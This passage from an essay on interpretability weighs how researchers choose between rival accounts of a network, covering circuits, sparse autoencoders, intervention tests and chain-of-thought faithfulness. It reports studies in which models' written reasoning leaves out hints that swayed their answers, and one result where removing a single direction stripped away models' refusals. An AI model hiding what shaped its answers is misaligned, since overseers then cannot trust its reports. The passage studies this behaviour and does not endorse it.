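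Suppose the gender unit is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Both subjects are singular, so the values are −2 and −1 for the man, and 2 and −1 for the woman. A researcher recodes each pair as its sum and its difference, as she did with the carry. This gives −3 and −1 for the man, and 1 and 3 for the woman. She then copies the woman's sum into the man's run, which leaves a sum of 1 and a difference of −1. When she undoes the recoding, the gender unit is 0 and the number direction is 1, so the model predicts a plural verb. Gender now appears to control the verb, although the gender unit isn't connected to anything.

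The paper calls such a variable a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always combine two such directions if the inputs form sufficiently tight and well-separated groups. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They also found parasite features in real models. In Pythia-1b, they trained a map that made a feminine subject lead to a plural verb, although English has no such rule. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates.

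They used the same kind of map to look for a carry in Llama-3.1-8B when it adds two-digit numbers. Previous researchers had proposed the carrying algorithm for this model but could not find a carry with rotations. The slightly more flexible map seemed to find one. A successful swap from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, for example, changes the answer from 91 to 81. But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map relied on, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. They could also use the signal that distinguishes sums with a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10. This suggests that the model does not normally use this "carry" to add.

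The experiment shows that a researcher could use a linear map, get the predicted answers after every swap, and still be wrong about how the model adds. It does not show that Llama adds without a carry. The model may have one elsewhere, and models can sometimes compensate when researchers remove a part. It is also hard to tell in general when a feature is parasitic, because the definition requires the two directions to be causally unrelated in the model's ordinary operation, and the paper has no general test for this.

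Part of the problem is that researchers choose an algorithm first, and the search then adjusts the map to fit it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) takes blocks of variables as given and characterizes the changes of representation that preserve every constructive abstraction, instead of looking for a match with one algorithm.

### Implementing and explaining

Geiger and colleagues are willing to keep a definition of implementation that is easy to satisfy. They think of a causal explanation as one we could use to change an outcome, and even the strangest alignment map meets this standard, because we can use it to set each of the algorithm's variables separately and predict what will happen. But they deny that every algorithm a system implements explains what the system does.

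In their view, people who want an explanation of a system's past behaviour usually also want to know how it will respond to new inputs or further training. Suppose a child can do the matched-pairs task with shapes and faces. If she does it by comparing the objects in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also be able to do it with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she can't, the three gates were not a good explanation of her success, even if some translation makes them fit everything she did before.

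On the permissive definition, both the model that adds by carrying and the model that has memorized its sums implement the carrying algorithm. But if we use that algorithm to predict how they will add longer numbers, we may be right about the first model and will probably be wrong about the second. Geiger and colleagues accept that a good explanation depends partly on what people want to know. Someone who cares only about two-digit sums may not need to distinguish the two models, but her interests don't affect whether either model can add longer numbers.

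Their view also bears on whether a model can make a mistake in applying its own method. Suppose a model adds by carrying, but loses the carry whenever one of the numbers is 47. The algorithm "carry, unless one of the numbers is 47" fits the model perfectly, so we can call the lost carry an error only if we prefer ordinary carrying as a description, even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for preferring it. The simpler algorithm may lead to better predictions, or the larger system may treat the wrong answers as errors and tend to correct them. Causal abstraction provides neither reason, since it only measures how well each algorithm fits.

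## What evidence favours one description of a network over another?

If several algorithms fit a network equally well, researchers need some other reason to prefer one, unless the descriptions are compatible. "The model carried the 1" and "the model multiplied these matrices" can both be true, because they describe the same process at different levels of detail. "The model carried the 1" and "the model looked up a memorized answer" conflict if each is meant to describe the whole method. Evidence can decide only between conflicting descriptions like these, because they imply different results when researchers intervene on the network.

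In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that there is one right explanation to find. In their view, a trained network's internal computations already amount to an explanation of its behaviour. A researcher's account is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if its steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. Explanatory faithfulness is a sensible goal, but testing for it requires a translation between steps and activations, and the original problem was how to choose that translation.

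### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether only one explanation of a network meets the field's usual standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 only if its two inputs differ. The network was small enough that they could try nearly every possible explanation.

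They began by looking for *circuits*, which are subsets of the network's units and connections. They deleted everything outside each circuit and ran what was left. They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read every unit in a circuit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into 0s and 1s. On average, 535.8 readings per circuit were consistent with the activations, or more than 45,000 in total. They did not count swapping 0 and 1 as a new reading.

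They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for each in the network. Both algorithms fitted perfectly under interchange interventions, and the search found 159 ways of matching them to the network's units.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the readings to one either.

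Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Some explanations that are incompatible in this sense can both be true. Two circuits may each be enough to compute XOR, just as either of two engines may be enough to keep a plane in the air. The explanations conflict only if someone claims that the intact network relies on one circuit and not the other, and removing each circuit in turn would help to test that claim.

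Different descriptions of a single unit can also be compatible, as with Shagrir's gate, which has three voltage ranges. Suppose a network has one unit that adds the two inputs and a second that is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and its output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's.

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output | First unit read as OR | First unit read as AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
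| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both readings group the first unit's values correctly. But if we read the unit as AND, the first two rows have the same internal states and different outputs, so of the two, only the OR reading can explain how the network produces XOR. Requiring consistency therefore excludes some descriptions, but Méloux and colleagues required it and still found tens of thousands of readings that passed.

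It isn't clear how far their result extends to language models. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, isolated its last few layers, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers did. They point out that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in still larger models should explain why it would.

### Features that change with the random seed

Researchers who study language models often begin with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few of them. Each direction is called a *feature*, and researchers name it by looking at the text that activates it. One feature might respond to percent signs and another to adverbs such as "often".

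If such a list showed the parts that the model really uses, training the autoencoder again should produce much the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. The order of each list is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one list with its best counterpart in the other. They counted a pair as shared if the two features pointed in nearly the same direction, both where the autoencoder reads the activations and where it rebuilds them.

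Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, shared only 30% of their roughly 131,000 features. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the smaller model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Autoencoders with more features had a smaller share in common, while longer training and some older types of autoencoder increased the share. Some of the unshared features were meaningful. For example, one autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but the nearest feature in the other responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages.

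Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a list is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than an inventory of the features the model "truly" uses. Two different lists can both be accurate, just as one map can divide a country into counties and another can divide it into postal districts. The lists conflict only if someone claims that the model computes with the features on one of them and no others.

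A follow-up study suggests that the lists agree on more than the matching shows. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features which reappear from seed to seed account for most of the autoencoder's success in reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. In an artificial example where the researchers knew the right answer, different autoencoders recovered the same low-dimensional space but chose different directions within it, much as two surveyors might agree on where a field is while one measures it along north and east and the other along north-east and north-west. It could therefore be true that the model keeps certain information in a particular plane, even if the directions identified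 as features within that plane depended on the seed.

### What an untrained network would show

A description can also be readable without reflecting anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies that could not predict text because their weights had been replaced with random numbers.

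Heap and colleagues scored the features by having another language model explain each one from examples of text that activated it. The same language model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other examples activated the feature. If the explanation is good, these judgements should be right more often than chance. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were surprisingly similar. As a further control, they gave a trained model a fresh random vector every time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation, and the scores fell almost to chance.

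A random network preserves some of the structure of its input. If the word "lion" always enters as the same vector, something distinctive about that vector may survive many layers of random multiplication, and an autoencoder can find it. The explanation "responds to *lion*" would then be true of the random network, but it wouldn't describe anything the network had learned to do.

Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate trained networks from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if those features are more abstract. In random models, most features kept responding to only one or a few tokens. So the trained models' features may well be meaningful, but a high readability score doesn't show that they are. Sutter and colleagues also used untrained networks as a control, and flexible maps "found" an algorithm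 in models that could not do the task. Passing a test is evidence of a learned algorithm only if networks that haven't learned it tend to fail.

### Swapping Texas for California

The usual way to decide between rival descriptions is to intervene on the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use one case from that study as their benchmark for a well-tested explanation. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

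Lindsey and colleagues first drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which others. In the graph, a feature associated with Texas became active before the model produced its answer. This supported the two-step account, but Šekrst and Geld rightly treat the graph as only a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues tested this hypothesis by suppressing the Texas feature and putting one for California in its place, after which the model answered "Sacramento".

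The two accounts predict different results here. If the model relied only on an association between Dallas and Austin, we would not expect it to name the capital of California. The experiment does not rule out that a direct association also contributes to the normal answer, because a model can use both mechanisms.

The features in the graph belong to a *replacement model*, a second network that researchers trained to imitate Claude and built to be easier to read. Researchers judge the imitation by whether its outputs match Claude's, but two networks can produce the same outputs while working differently, so the graph primarily explains the replacement. Šekrst and Geld give more weight to the intervention than to the graph, because Claude itself answered "Sacramento". If the replacement had badly misrepresented Claude, its predictions about Claude would probably have failed. This reduces the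 problem but doesn't remove it, because the researchers used the replacement to identify the state they changed.

A successful swap also shows only that a state *can* control the answer. The supposed carry in Llama passed the same kind of test, but removing it hardly affected the model's sums. Researchers need to check whether removing the state makes the model worse at the task, and whether changing it has only the effects that its name implies. These checks take time, and Šekrst and Geld note that each graph requires a lot of human effort for a single prompt, while people use the model billions of times a day.

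### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A description that someone has fitted to one set of questions should also help with others. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this by trying to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would make mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of question. Their most successful method goes as follows:

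1. On familiar questions, they use distributed alignment search to locate a variable from an algorithm for the task. In the task where the model has to name who received a mango, the variable records whether the giver was named first or second.
2. They run the model on a new question, perhaps with names from another language, and copy the state of that variable into several familiar questions that the model gets right.
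3. If the model's answers to the familiar questions change as the algorithm says they should, they predict that it will answer the new question correctly. The idea is that the model has computed the variable properly and is still using its usual method.

They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the task with names, changing the language reduced the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. The method scored 0.997 at predicting which answers were right, while the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities of its output, scored at most 0.767. In another task, the model judged whether an item's price was between two limits. When the currency changed, the method scored 0.856 and the model's confidence scored 0.631.

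The method did best in 8 of 10 such tests. Confidence was often just as good on familiar questions, so the method's advantage was mainly on new ones. That advantage also depended on knowing the mechanism. On familiar questions from a multiple-choice exam that mixes subjects such as law and algebra, the method did no better than confidence, probably because the questions share little except their format. On an instruction-following task with longer prompts, confidence scored 0.931 and the method 0.860.

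Huang and colleagues suggest that if interchange interventions work equally well at two proposed locations for a variable, we should prefer the one that better predicts the model's behaviour. They found that some states in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted mistakes poorly. They attribute this to the model computing these states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

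This is a harder test than fitting an algorithm to old answers, and it bears directly on whether the model's method generalizes. But Huang and colleagues took one algorithm for each task from earlier research and did not compare it with rivals. A good prediction shows that the variable they located tracks something important for success, though another algorithm that uses the same variable could have predicted the same mistakes.

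### How many interventions a claim costs

Every experiment covers a finite number of prompts, so even a well-designed intervention can succeed by luck. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies which claims about a mechanism a finite experiment can establish and how many interventions it needs.

Behaviour alone may not show which of two networks is running. In one example, a small network feeds its signals back into itself, and another passes them along a chain. At a chosen delay, both produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. If an experimenter also records one unit inside the network, about 17 trials are enough for odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one.

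The difference between these cases is a matter of what He and colleagues call *information distance*. This is the average evidence per trial that separates the actual mechanism from the closest mechanism that would make the claim false:

*D*\* = max<sub>*w*</sub> inf<sub>θ′</sub> Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *w*<sub>*a*</sub> KL(*P*<sub>θ</sub><sup>*a*</sup> ‖ *P*<sub>θ′</sub><sup>*a*</sup>)

Here θ is the actual mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism under which the claim is false, and *a* is an action the experimenter can take, such as a particular intervention. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one trial of *a* gives against θ′ when θ is true. The experimenter divides her trials among the actions in the proportions *w* that work best against the θ′ that is hardest to exclude.

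If *D*\* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. If *D*\* is greater than zero, a procedure that is certain to establish the claim eventually, and that asserts false claims with probability at most α, needs at least log(1/α)/*D*\* trials on average.

Suppose someone claims that copying the state of certain components changes the answer as predicted in more than 90% of cases, and we accept a 5% risk of error. If the true rate is 95%, *D*\* is about 0.0167 and the claim needs at least 180 interventions. If the true rate is 91%, *D*\* is about 0.00057 and the claim needs more than 5,200. The number of interventions needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the 90% threshold, so a claim that is only just true can take a very large number to confirm.

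### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

He and colleagues applied this to the size of circuits. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence of 0s and 1s has contained an odd number of 1s so far, and all 30 were always right. They then found the smallest set of units in each network that carries this information, meaning that copying those units' values from another run makes the network give the other run's answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

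They did the same for six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, this time using *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that draw on earlier positions in the text. The task was again to name the recipient, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" reverses the correct answer. The researchers ran a model on both prompts, copied the outputs of a set of heads from one run into the other, and checked whether the preferred name changed. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. Changing the preferred name took three heads in the original GPT-2 small, but two in the five models that others had trained with different seeds.

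In each of those five models, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough, whereas Méloux and colleagues found many circuits. Each model had a single answer once the researchers studying the five models had fixed the components in advance, required the smallest set, and chosen to test it inside the intact network by copying in states from another run.

They then tested seven models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights on up to three tasks: choosing the right name, recalling the capital of a country, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for small sets of heads and ran a pilot experiment to estimate how well those sets worked. Before the main experiment, they registered claims of the form "at most *k* heads are enough", along with the threshold, the candidate sets and the predicted number of interventions. They ran each test until the evidence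 was strong enough for a *certificate*, which allows at most a 5% risk of asserting a false claim.

Of the 223 claims they tested, 220 received certificates, after between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. For 89% of these, the number of interventions was within the range they had registered. Every certified set also passed the threshold on fresh prompts. The high success rate is partly due to selection, since they ran only the tests whose predicted number of interventions was within their limit. The other three claims may still be true, because failing to obtain a certificate does not refute a claim.

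Researchers more often measure a circuit's success on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if the result is above the threshold. In He and colleagues' tests on the GPT-2 models, when a circuit's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, the false claim passed this check 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

Showing that no smaller circuit would suffice takes more work, because researchers have to rule out every smaller set. Checking every pair of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. The researchers established the exact size of the smallest circuit in 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the one with 1.5 billion weights needed exactly two heads, while a smaller and a larger one needed exactly three.

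Interventions also supported claims about refusal in five models. Removing one direction from the residual stream reduced the models' refusal rates on 572 harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made them refuse nearly all harmless requests.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guards against an unrepresentative sample of prompts, but it does not justify the researchers' earlier choice of components and threshold. If they had required 95% success instead of 90%, some of the models that differ only in their seed would have needed three heads instead of two. In one model, the circuit size at the 95% threshold went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training, while the model's accuracy hardly changed. A claim that a model's circuit has two heads is therefore incomplete without the threshold.

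Choosing a threshold doesn't make the resulting claim observer-relative. How many people it takes to lift a piano depends on how high they have to lift it, but whether three people can lift it a metre doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. "Two heads are enough for 90%" and "three heads are needed for 95%" can also both be true of the same model, because they predict the results of different tests.

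The more important gap is between a circuit and an algorithm. We can know that two heads carry the answer without knowing how the model worked it out. One network could split a step between two heads and another could split the same step among three, so networks with circuits of different sizes may run the same algorithm. Two networks could also each need two heads but use them quite differently.

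He and colleagues note that their certificates also apply to learned subspaces, such as those that distributed alignment search finds. A certificate could establish that swapping the supposed carry in Llama usually changes the sum as predicted, but not that Llama normally uses that carry. This objection applies less to their experiments on attention heads, because they copied whole outputs from one run to another rather than training a map that could learn the task itself.

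### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Someone may want to know whether two networks work the same way without knowing how either one works. Sun and Toneva (2026) call this relation *interpretive equivalence* in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

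Nobody can check every such network, so they use a sample. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't contribute to its performance on the task, which should leave its method intact. They then measure how close two networks are by how well a linear transformation can turn one's activations into the other's. If two models use the same method, each should be as close to the other as to its own variants. Their score, *congruity*, is 1 if a model's own variant is closer to it than the other model is half of the time, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

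To check the congruity score, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected order, and two rely on counting. They built each algorithm into a transformer by hand and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The score therefore also reflects how similar two methods are, which makes sense if "sorts the list" is a correct but less detailed description of several methods.

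Sun and Toneva then returned to the task of naming the recipient, for which earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Although the models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion weights, average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain.

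This avoids the need to guess an algorithm and then search for it, but some choices remain. To make variants of the real models, Sun and Toneva relied on earlier findings about which parts belong to the circuit. If those findings were wrong, some variants might not preserve the model's method. Sun and Toneva also define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of detail, because they found that definitions without one give absurd results.

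In principle, researchers could use the same comparison for 36 + 59. They could build one network that carries and another that looks up memorized sums, and see which one the language model resembles more. A clear result would favour one description without anyone having to decide in advance which activations are the carry. But the comparison could only rank methods that researchers had thought to build, and a model trained on text may use a different one.

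## Is written reasoning part of the computation or a report on it?

In the example of 36 + 59, the model explained its method only after it had answered, so the explanation could not have affected the answer of 95. Many models now write out their steps first. Suppose the model writes "6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1" before it answers. These words become part of its input, so they can affect the answer. If a researcher changes "carry 1" to "carry 0" and the model then answers 85, that is good evidence that it was using the written steps.

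The same words also describe a way of adding, and readers tend to take them as a report of what the model did. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that build a chain of thought into a model or dataset also treat it as a way of interpreting the model. But a chain of thought can contribute to an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. It could also describe the process accurately but contribute nothing, if the model had computed the answer before it started writing.

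### Tokens as state and as English

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, distinguish *reasoning tokens* from *reasoning text*, which is what the same tokens mean to someone who reads them as English. They regard the tokens as the model's *state*, the information that one step of a process passes on to the next:

*S*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *S*<sub>*k*</sub> ⊕ *M*(*S*<sub>*k*</sub>)

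Here *S*<sub>*k*</sub> is the whole input so far, including the user's question, *M* is the model, which produces one more token, and ⊕ adds that token to the end. Software usually stores the activations from earlier positions to save time. Without the stored copies, the model would compute the same activations from the tokens, so storing them adds no information.

Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard between resets. She would write down intermediate results, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out any calculation she could finish within ten seconds. Someone who read the board afterwards would not see those calculations and might misread the abbreviations.

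Their other example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get each number, the program multiplies earlier numbers in pairs from opposite ends of the list and adds the products, so 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. It needs the stored list to compute 42, but the list doesn't include the multiplications. Another program could add 10 to every number before storing it and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, but it would still report 42.

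One of these readings of the list is better than the other, which was not true of the labels for the AND/OR gate. If 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24 had their ordinary values, the rule for Catalan numbers would give 1,002. The program doesn't use the list that way, which counts against the ordinary reading.

We can test the English reading of a chain of thought in the same way. This is a stricter test than researchers have for activations, because the ordinary meaning of the words fixes the interpretation in advance. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues depended on the freedom to build an alignment map that made the chosen algorithm fit. A researcher who changes "carry 1" to "carry 0" has no such freedom, since the answer should now become 85. If it does, and similar edits to other sums also work, the model is probably using the words much as a reader would. The test still won't show how the model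 got from 6 + 9 to 15, because the model did that without writing anything down.

Levy and colleagues treat it as established that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation. But their coded program shows only that tokens could function differently from what their wording suggests. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens in ordinary language models.

### Faithful to what?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a common definition of faithfulness, which requires an explanation to match the model's true reasoning process. A follower of Searle could object that a machine has no true reasoning process until someone interprets it. Someone else could cite the theorem of Sutter and colleagues to object that it has too many. In either case, the text would have no definite process to match, so calling it "faithful" would have no clear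 meaning.

Researchers compare the text with several things, most of which don't depend on how anyone interprets the network, so this objection is too hasty.

| What the text should match | What researchers do | Do they have to translate activations? |
|---|---|---|
| An influence on the answer | Add a hint to the question, then check whether the answer changes and whether the text mentions the hint | No |
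| The effect of the text itself | Cut or alter the text and see whether the answer changes | No |
| Behaviour on other inputs | Change a factor that the text presents as decisive | No |
| Steps or concepts inside the model | Look for them in the activations and intervene on them | Yes |

Suppose a model answers A to a question, but answers C when someone adds that a professor favours C. It would still switch to C if engineers renamed the voltages, reordered the hidden units or rotated the residual stream. Searle could accept this result because it concerns what causes the machine's output and doesn't require calling the process a computation.

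The researchers also have to decide whether the text mentions the professor. That depends on what English words mean, but English speakers settled the meaning of "professor" long before the experiment, so the decision is not a matter of taste.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with their own statements, describes a test of the third kind. If a model gives an applicant's low income as its reason for refusing a loan, for example, it should approve the same application with a higher income. This test treats the text as a prediction about behaviour, so it doesn't require a unique algorithm either.

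The objection is more serious for tests that look inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ask whether a model's chain of thought engages the same internal concepts that support its direct answer, and whether those concepts drive the answer. They report that some important concepts never appear in the text. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how information develops through a model's layers with how it emerges in the text. Both methods require choosing which patterns of activations represent which concepts, so their results are only as reliable as that choice.

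### Hints that go unmentioned

Young (2026) recounts the best-known early test in *Lie to Me*. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chains of thought. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes this as a test of the idea that a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. If two prompts lead to similar reasoning but different answers, something in the prompts must have affected the answer by another route. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) builds its definition on this idea and counts reasoning as unfaithful if the prompt can influence the answer without going through it.

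In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a larger test on *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Young, they used six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

In 2026, Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. He asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that favoured a particular wrong answer. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, and an answer key supposedly obtained without authorization. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model if the model switched to the favoured answer, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's text acknowledged that the answer depended on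 the hint. As a second measure, a program searched the texts for telltale phrases, and three other language models judged those in which it found none.

| Model | Faithful according to the second measure | Faithful according to Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
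| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Two measures applied to the same texts rank Qwen3.5-27B first and seventh of the 12 models for faithfulness. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion study, adds a third measure that uses only the phrase search. The three give overall rates of 69.7%, 82.6% and 74.4%. They disagree partly over what should count as faithful, because a text can mention a professor without indicating that the professor's opinion decided the answer. A faithfulness rate therefore needs its criterion stated alongside it. The rate isn't arbitrary, but rates from different studies are hard to compare.

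DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is nearly twice what Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgment, and that the company serving the model may have updated it. So we can't conclude that models became more open between the two studies. The test also doesn't show whether a hint caused any particular switch, since a model that is unsure of its answer may switch for another reason and happen to pick the hinted one.

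The rates also depended on the kind of hint. Sonnet 4 judged that the models acknowledged the unauthorized answer key 79.4% of the time and the professor 53.9% of the time, but the supposed earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. Young cites an even larger difference in a study by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So how often a model acknowledges one kind of influence is a poor guide to how often it will acknowledge another.

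Users may see the final response but not the chain of thought. In Young's rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses did. He interprets the gap as suppression, though a short response would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. It counts solutions in which a model presents a blatantly illogical step as sound. Models may simply not notice the error. When the researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own solutions in a separate session, it called a step clearly illogical in all 13 solutions where people had confirmed such an error, but also in 40 of the other 56. Its verdicts are therefore weak evidence that it had recognised the errors.

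### Can a text be faithful if it leaves out the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete chains of thought as unfaithful. A network does a great deal in parallel, so any short text has to leave something out. They tested three small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on multi-step questions. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful by the usual standard.

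They then separated two routes by which a hint could have had its effect. For each question, they had the model write one chain of thought without the hint and one with it, and kept cases in which the second text did not mention the hint. They mixed the questions and texts in two ways:

1. To measure the *direct effect*, they gave the model the question with the hint, followed by the text it had written without the hint. Any rise in the probability of the hinted answer must come from the hint in the question.
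2. To measure the *indirect effect*, they gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the text it had written with the hint. Any rise must come from the text.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and task. A text that didn't mention the professor still moved the model towards the professor's answer, so these texts did not merely justify an answer the model would have given anyway. But a reader would not learn from such a text why its argument favoured that answer, and calling the text faithful without adding this would be misleading.

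The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was a tag that gave the answer away, while the indirect effect was usually larger when the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the suggested answer. The same model can therefore rely on its written reasoning in one case and largely bypass it in another.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models would mention more hints if they had more room for explanation. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, it was close to 90%. But even if each chain of thought had only an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did would be about 89%, and a user who read only one would usually find no mention of it. The result does show that this model could mention the professor. For the other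 two kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

Another way to find out whether a model uses its chain of thought is to alter it. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes, then checked whether the model's answer changed. Young reports that the effect varied a lot from task to task. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that, in the family of models Lanham's team tested, one with 13 billion weights depended on its chain of thought more than smaller and larger ones did.

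If changing a model's written reasoning never changes its answer, the text was not an essential part of the computation, though it might still describe steps that the model carried out internally. If a change does alter the answer, the text mattered, but the explanation it gives in English could still be wrong.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined when models settle on an answer. They stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at various points in their written reasoning and made them answer immediately. They also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from activations, and asked another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

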